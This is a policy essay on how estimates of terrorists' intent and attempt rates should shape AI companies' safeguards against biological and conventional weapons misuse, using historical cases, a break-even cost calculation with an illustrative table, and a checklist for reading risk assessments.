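Intent can also change faster than companies can build safeguards. A single widely reported attack could inspire imitators within weeks, whereas Anthropic took eleven months to discover that its filters weren't running for a large group of users. A company that waited for evidence of more attempts would probably still be testing its filters when the attempts came. Companies also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so decisions about models with public weights have to allow for people who become attackers later.

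The third reason is the size of the possible harm. In its August report, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic estimated that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. With losses that large, an expensive precaution could be worth its cost even if attackers are very rare.

The historical record seems to suggest the opposite. Fears of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped take the United States to war in Iraq, but the terrorists who experimented with such weapons over the next two decades made only crude ones. At its height, the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, yet it produced only chlorine devices and weak mustard gas. In 2016, one gunman in Orlando killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters of 2001 did.

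These failures may be a poor guide if AI makes the technical work much easier, because militant groups have members who could use the help. The masterminds of five major jihadist attacks between 1993 and 2005 all had university degrees. But easier technical work raises the risk only to the extent that someone attempts it, and attackers may not attempt it if they can kill many people with guns, as the Orlando gunman did.

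### How an assumed attacker skews priorities

An assessment that leaves out intent still assumes an attacker, as every technical test does. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that companies and their advisers have focused too much on one such attacker, the "lone wolf virus terrorist". They describe a 2023 briefing next door to the White House, to which the scientist Rocco Casagrande brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could, if properly assembled, cause a pandemic. Casagrande told officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The briefing illustrated what a chatbot could explain, but it gave no evidence of how many people would want to use the ingredients.

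Hersman and Nelson worry that this focus leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. They also point out that chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't spread between people need different technical steps from a pandemic virus, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of another. Their first point is weaker than their second, because Anthropic's policy has had a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs" since March 2025, according to the company's version history.

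This narrow focus leaves other work undone. Officials and safety teams have limited time and money, and the more they use on engineered plagues, the less they have for countering cyberattacks by states and criminal gangs, which happen all the time. Repeated warnings can also make a threat seem more likely just by making it familiar. In 2009, President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer", but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists learned to drive vehicles into crowds and to broadcast their killings live.

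Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that AI companies are making this mistake with guns and bombs. He wants them to hire experts in terrorism and conventional weapons alongside their biologists, and to consider how likely a threat is as well as how large. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing (five deaths, by his count) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the 2015 Paris attacks (130). He thinks knowledge, planning and logistics explain most of the difference in deaths, and that AI can help attackers with all three.

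The comparison between the San Bernardino and Paris attacks exaggerates what AI could do. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while the Paris attackers were a larger team backed by the Islamic State, and a chatbot can't supply accomplices. The recommendation to hire terrorism experts doesn't depend on this example, though, because those experts could tell a company whether past plots failed for lack of information or lack of people.

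Heath notes that Tech Against Terrorism announced the first AI benchmark devoted to terrorism only in July 2026, and that two earlier academic tests were one-off exercises. Heath proposes regular red-teaming exercises on terrorism, a system for companies and governments to share intelligence about terrorists' use of AI, and permanent staff working on terrorism in government AI institutes. The intelligence-sharing system is the most useful of these for estimating attempts because, as Hersman and Nelson observe, companies lack classified information about attackers, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users.

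Making terrorism a separate risk category would help less, because terrorism is defined by motive, while categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks are defined by means. A terrorist seeking a biological weapon would fall under two categories. A company could then count the same risk twice, or each team could assume the other was handling it. It would be simpler to require companies to state which attackers each existing category covers and why.

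In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the blogger almauroni challenges those who warn of AI-assisted bioterrorism to name a terrorist group with both the ability and the wish to attempt it. He asks why a disturbed loner wouldn't just buy a rifle, and thinks that using intelligence agencies to find dangerous actors would work better than regulating AI. His question about the rifle is a good one, and few capability assessments try to answer it. But naming a group is the wrong test for people who act alone, who are also the attackers intelligence agencies are least likely to notice.

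### A break-even calculation

Both sides can be partly right, because the need to know the attempt rate depends on how much a safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents. A break-even calculation finds the lowest number of attempts that would justify the safeguard:

Break-even attempts per year = C / (f × u × H)

Here C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, u is how much AI raises the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, f is the share of that increase that the safeguard removes, and H is the harm from an epidemic.

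Most of the values come from Righetti's AI scenario, in which AI raises science graduates' chance of laboratory success by 10 percentage points. Multiplying that increase by the chances of operational success (26%) and escalation (20%) gives a rise of 0.52 percentage points in the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people, AI adds 13,000 expected deaths per attempt. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each, so the extra harm per attempt is about $108 billion.

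The costs and effectiveness of the three safeguards below are invented. The last column compares the break-even rate with Righetti's rate of 0.03 attempts per million science graduates a year, or 0.6 attempts a year among 20 million graduates.

| Yearly cost | Share of added risk removed | Break-even attempts | Break-even rate per million graduates | Margin below Righetti's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
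| $100 million | 50% | One every 540 years | 0.00009 | 325 times |
| $2 billion | 50% | One every 27 years | 0.0018 | 16 times |
| $20 billion | 90% | One every 5 years | 0.010 | 3 times |

The $100 million safeguard is worth having even if Righetti's rate is a hundred times too high, so its owner doesn't need to settle the dispute about intent. The $2 billion safeguard would not be worth having if the rate were that far off. Rose Hadshar's count of past cases, which implies 0.002 attempts per million, would just justify it, but the overall best guess in Righetti's appendix, 0.001 per million, would not. Anyone deciding whether to adopt it needs a terrorism scholar's help, because two reasonable readings of much the same records lead to opposite decisions.

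The cost of a filter includes the useful research it blocks as well as the price of running it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks questions about toxins may also obstruct such research. If it delayed medicines that would have saved 240 lives a year, those deaths alone would add $2 billion to its cost. Keeping a very capable model from the public could cost far more, so a company that wants to justify either withholding or releasing one has to estimate attempts at misuse.

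Other errors use up the same margin. If nine out of ten attackers blocked by one company turned to another company's model, the cheapest safeguard would remove only 5% of the added risk instead of 50%, and its margin would shrink from 325 to 32, too small to cover a hundredfold error in the attempt rate. Anthropic similarly says that the overall risk depends on many developers. A technical expert can find out whether the other models are equally helpful, but both groups are needed to judge whether a frustrated plotter would look for one.

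Terrorism scholars' records are especially useful for ruling out high attempt rates, though they can't distinguish well between low ones. Righetti's estimate of the rate could be too low as well as too high, and this uncertainty can strengthen the case for precautions. If the true rate were equally likely to be a hundredth of the estimate, equal to it, or a hundred times as high, the average would be about 34 times the estimate, and even the $20 billion safeguard would be well worth its cost. But past cases make the highest rate very unlikely, because it implies 1,800 serious attempts by science graduates over 30 years, and scholars know of about two.

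Anthropic's estimates for new weapons show the same sensitivity. If a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe means expected damage of $200 billion a year, the expected damage is $40 billion a year at the top of Anthropic's range and $100 million at the bottom. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would be well worth buying at the top of the range but not worth the money at the bottom.

### Choosing between threats

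Intent is hardest to leave out when a company must decide which threat deserves more attention. Suppose AI adds two expected deaths to each conventional attack in which the attacker uses it. One AI-assisted attempt at an epidemic, which adds 13,000 expected deaths, then matters as much as 6,500 such attacks.

If Righetti's figure of 0.6 epidemic attempts a year is right, AI would have to assist about 3,900 conventional attacks a year to add as many deaths as it would through epidemics. That is close to the total number of terrorist attacks in an average year, since the Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 over roughly half a century. In that case, the companies would be right to emphasize pandemics. But if the epidemic rate is a hundred times lower, 39 AI-assisted attacks a year would be enough, and Brobst would have a strong case. A better virology test couldn't settle which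 threat adds more deaths, because that depends mainly on how often people attempt each kind of attack.

The evidence needed for conventional attacks is at least easier to collect. Assuming the same two deaths per attack, a $100 million safeguard that removed half of AI's effect would pay for itself only if it covered at least 12 AI-assisted attacks a year. Tech Against Terrorism had counted about 30 public cases, or roughly ten a year if they occurred over about three years. A modest correction for unreported cases could therefore determine whether the safeguard pays for itself.

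### A checklist for reading an assessment

1. **Who supplied each factor?** Find the name and field of the person behind each number, including any number that appears only as a word such as "unlikely". If a biologist or an AI evaluator estimated how many people would try, look for the cases behind the estimate. If there are none, treat it as a guess.
2. **What did the assessment assume about attackers?** Look for their training, money, number of accomplices, choice of weapon and willingness to keep going. These assumptions are often in the description of a test's participants, and not in any section about threats. Check whether the conclusion covers attackers whom the test left out.
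3. **Which conclusion depends on those assumptions?** Divide the attempt rate by 100, then multiply it by 100, and see which recommendations change. Rule out any rate that would have produced far more known cases than scholars have found. If the assessment gives no rate, work out the lowest one that would justify its recommendation, and ask a terrorism scholar whether the true rate is likely to be higher.
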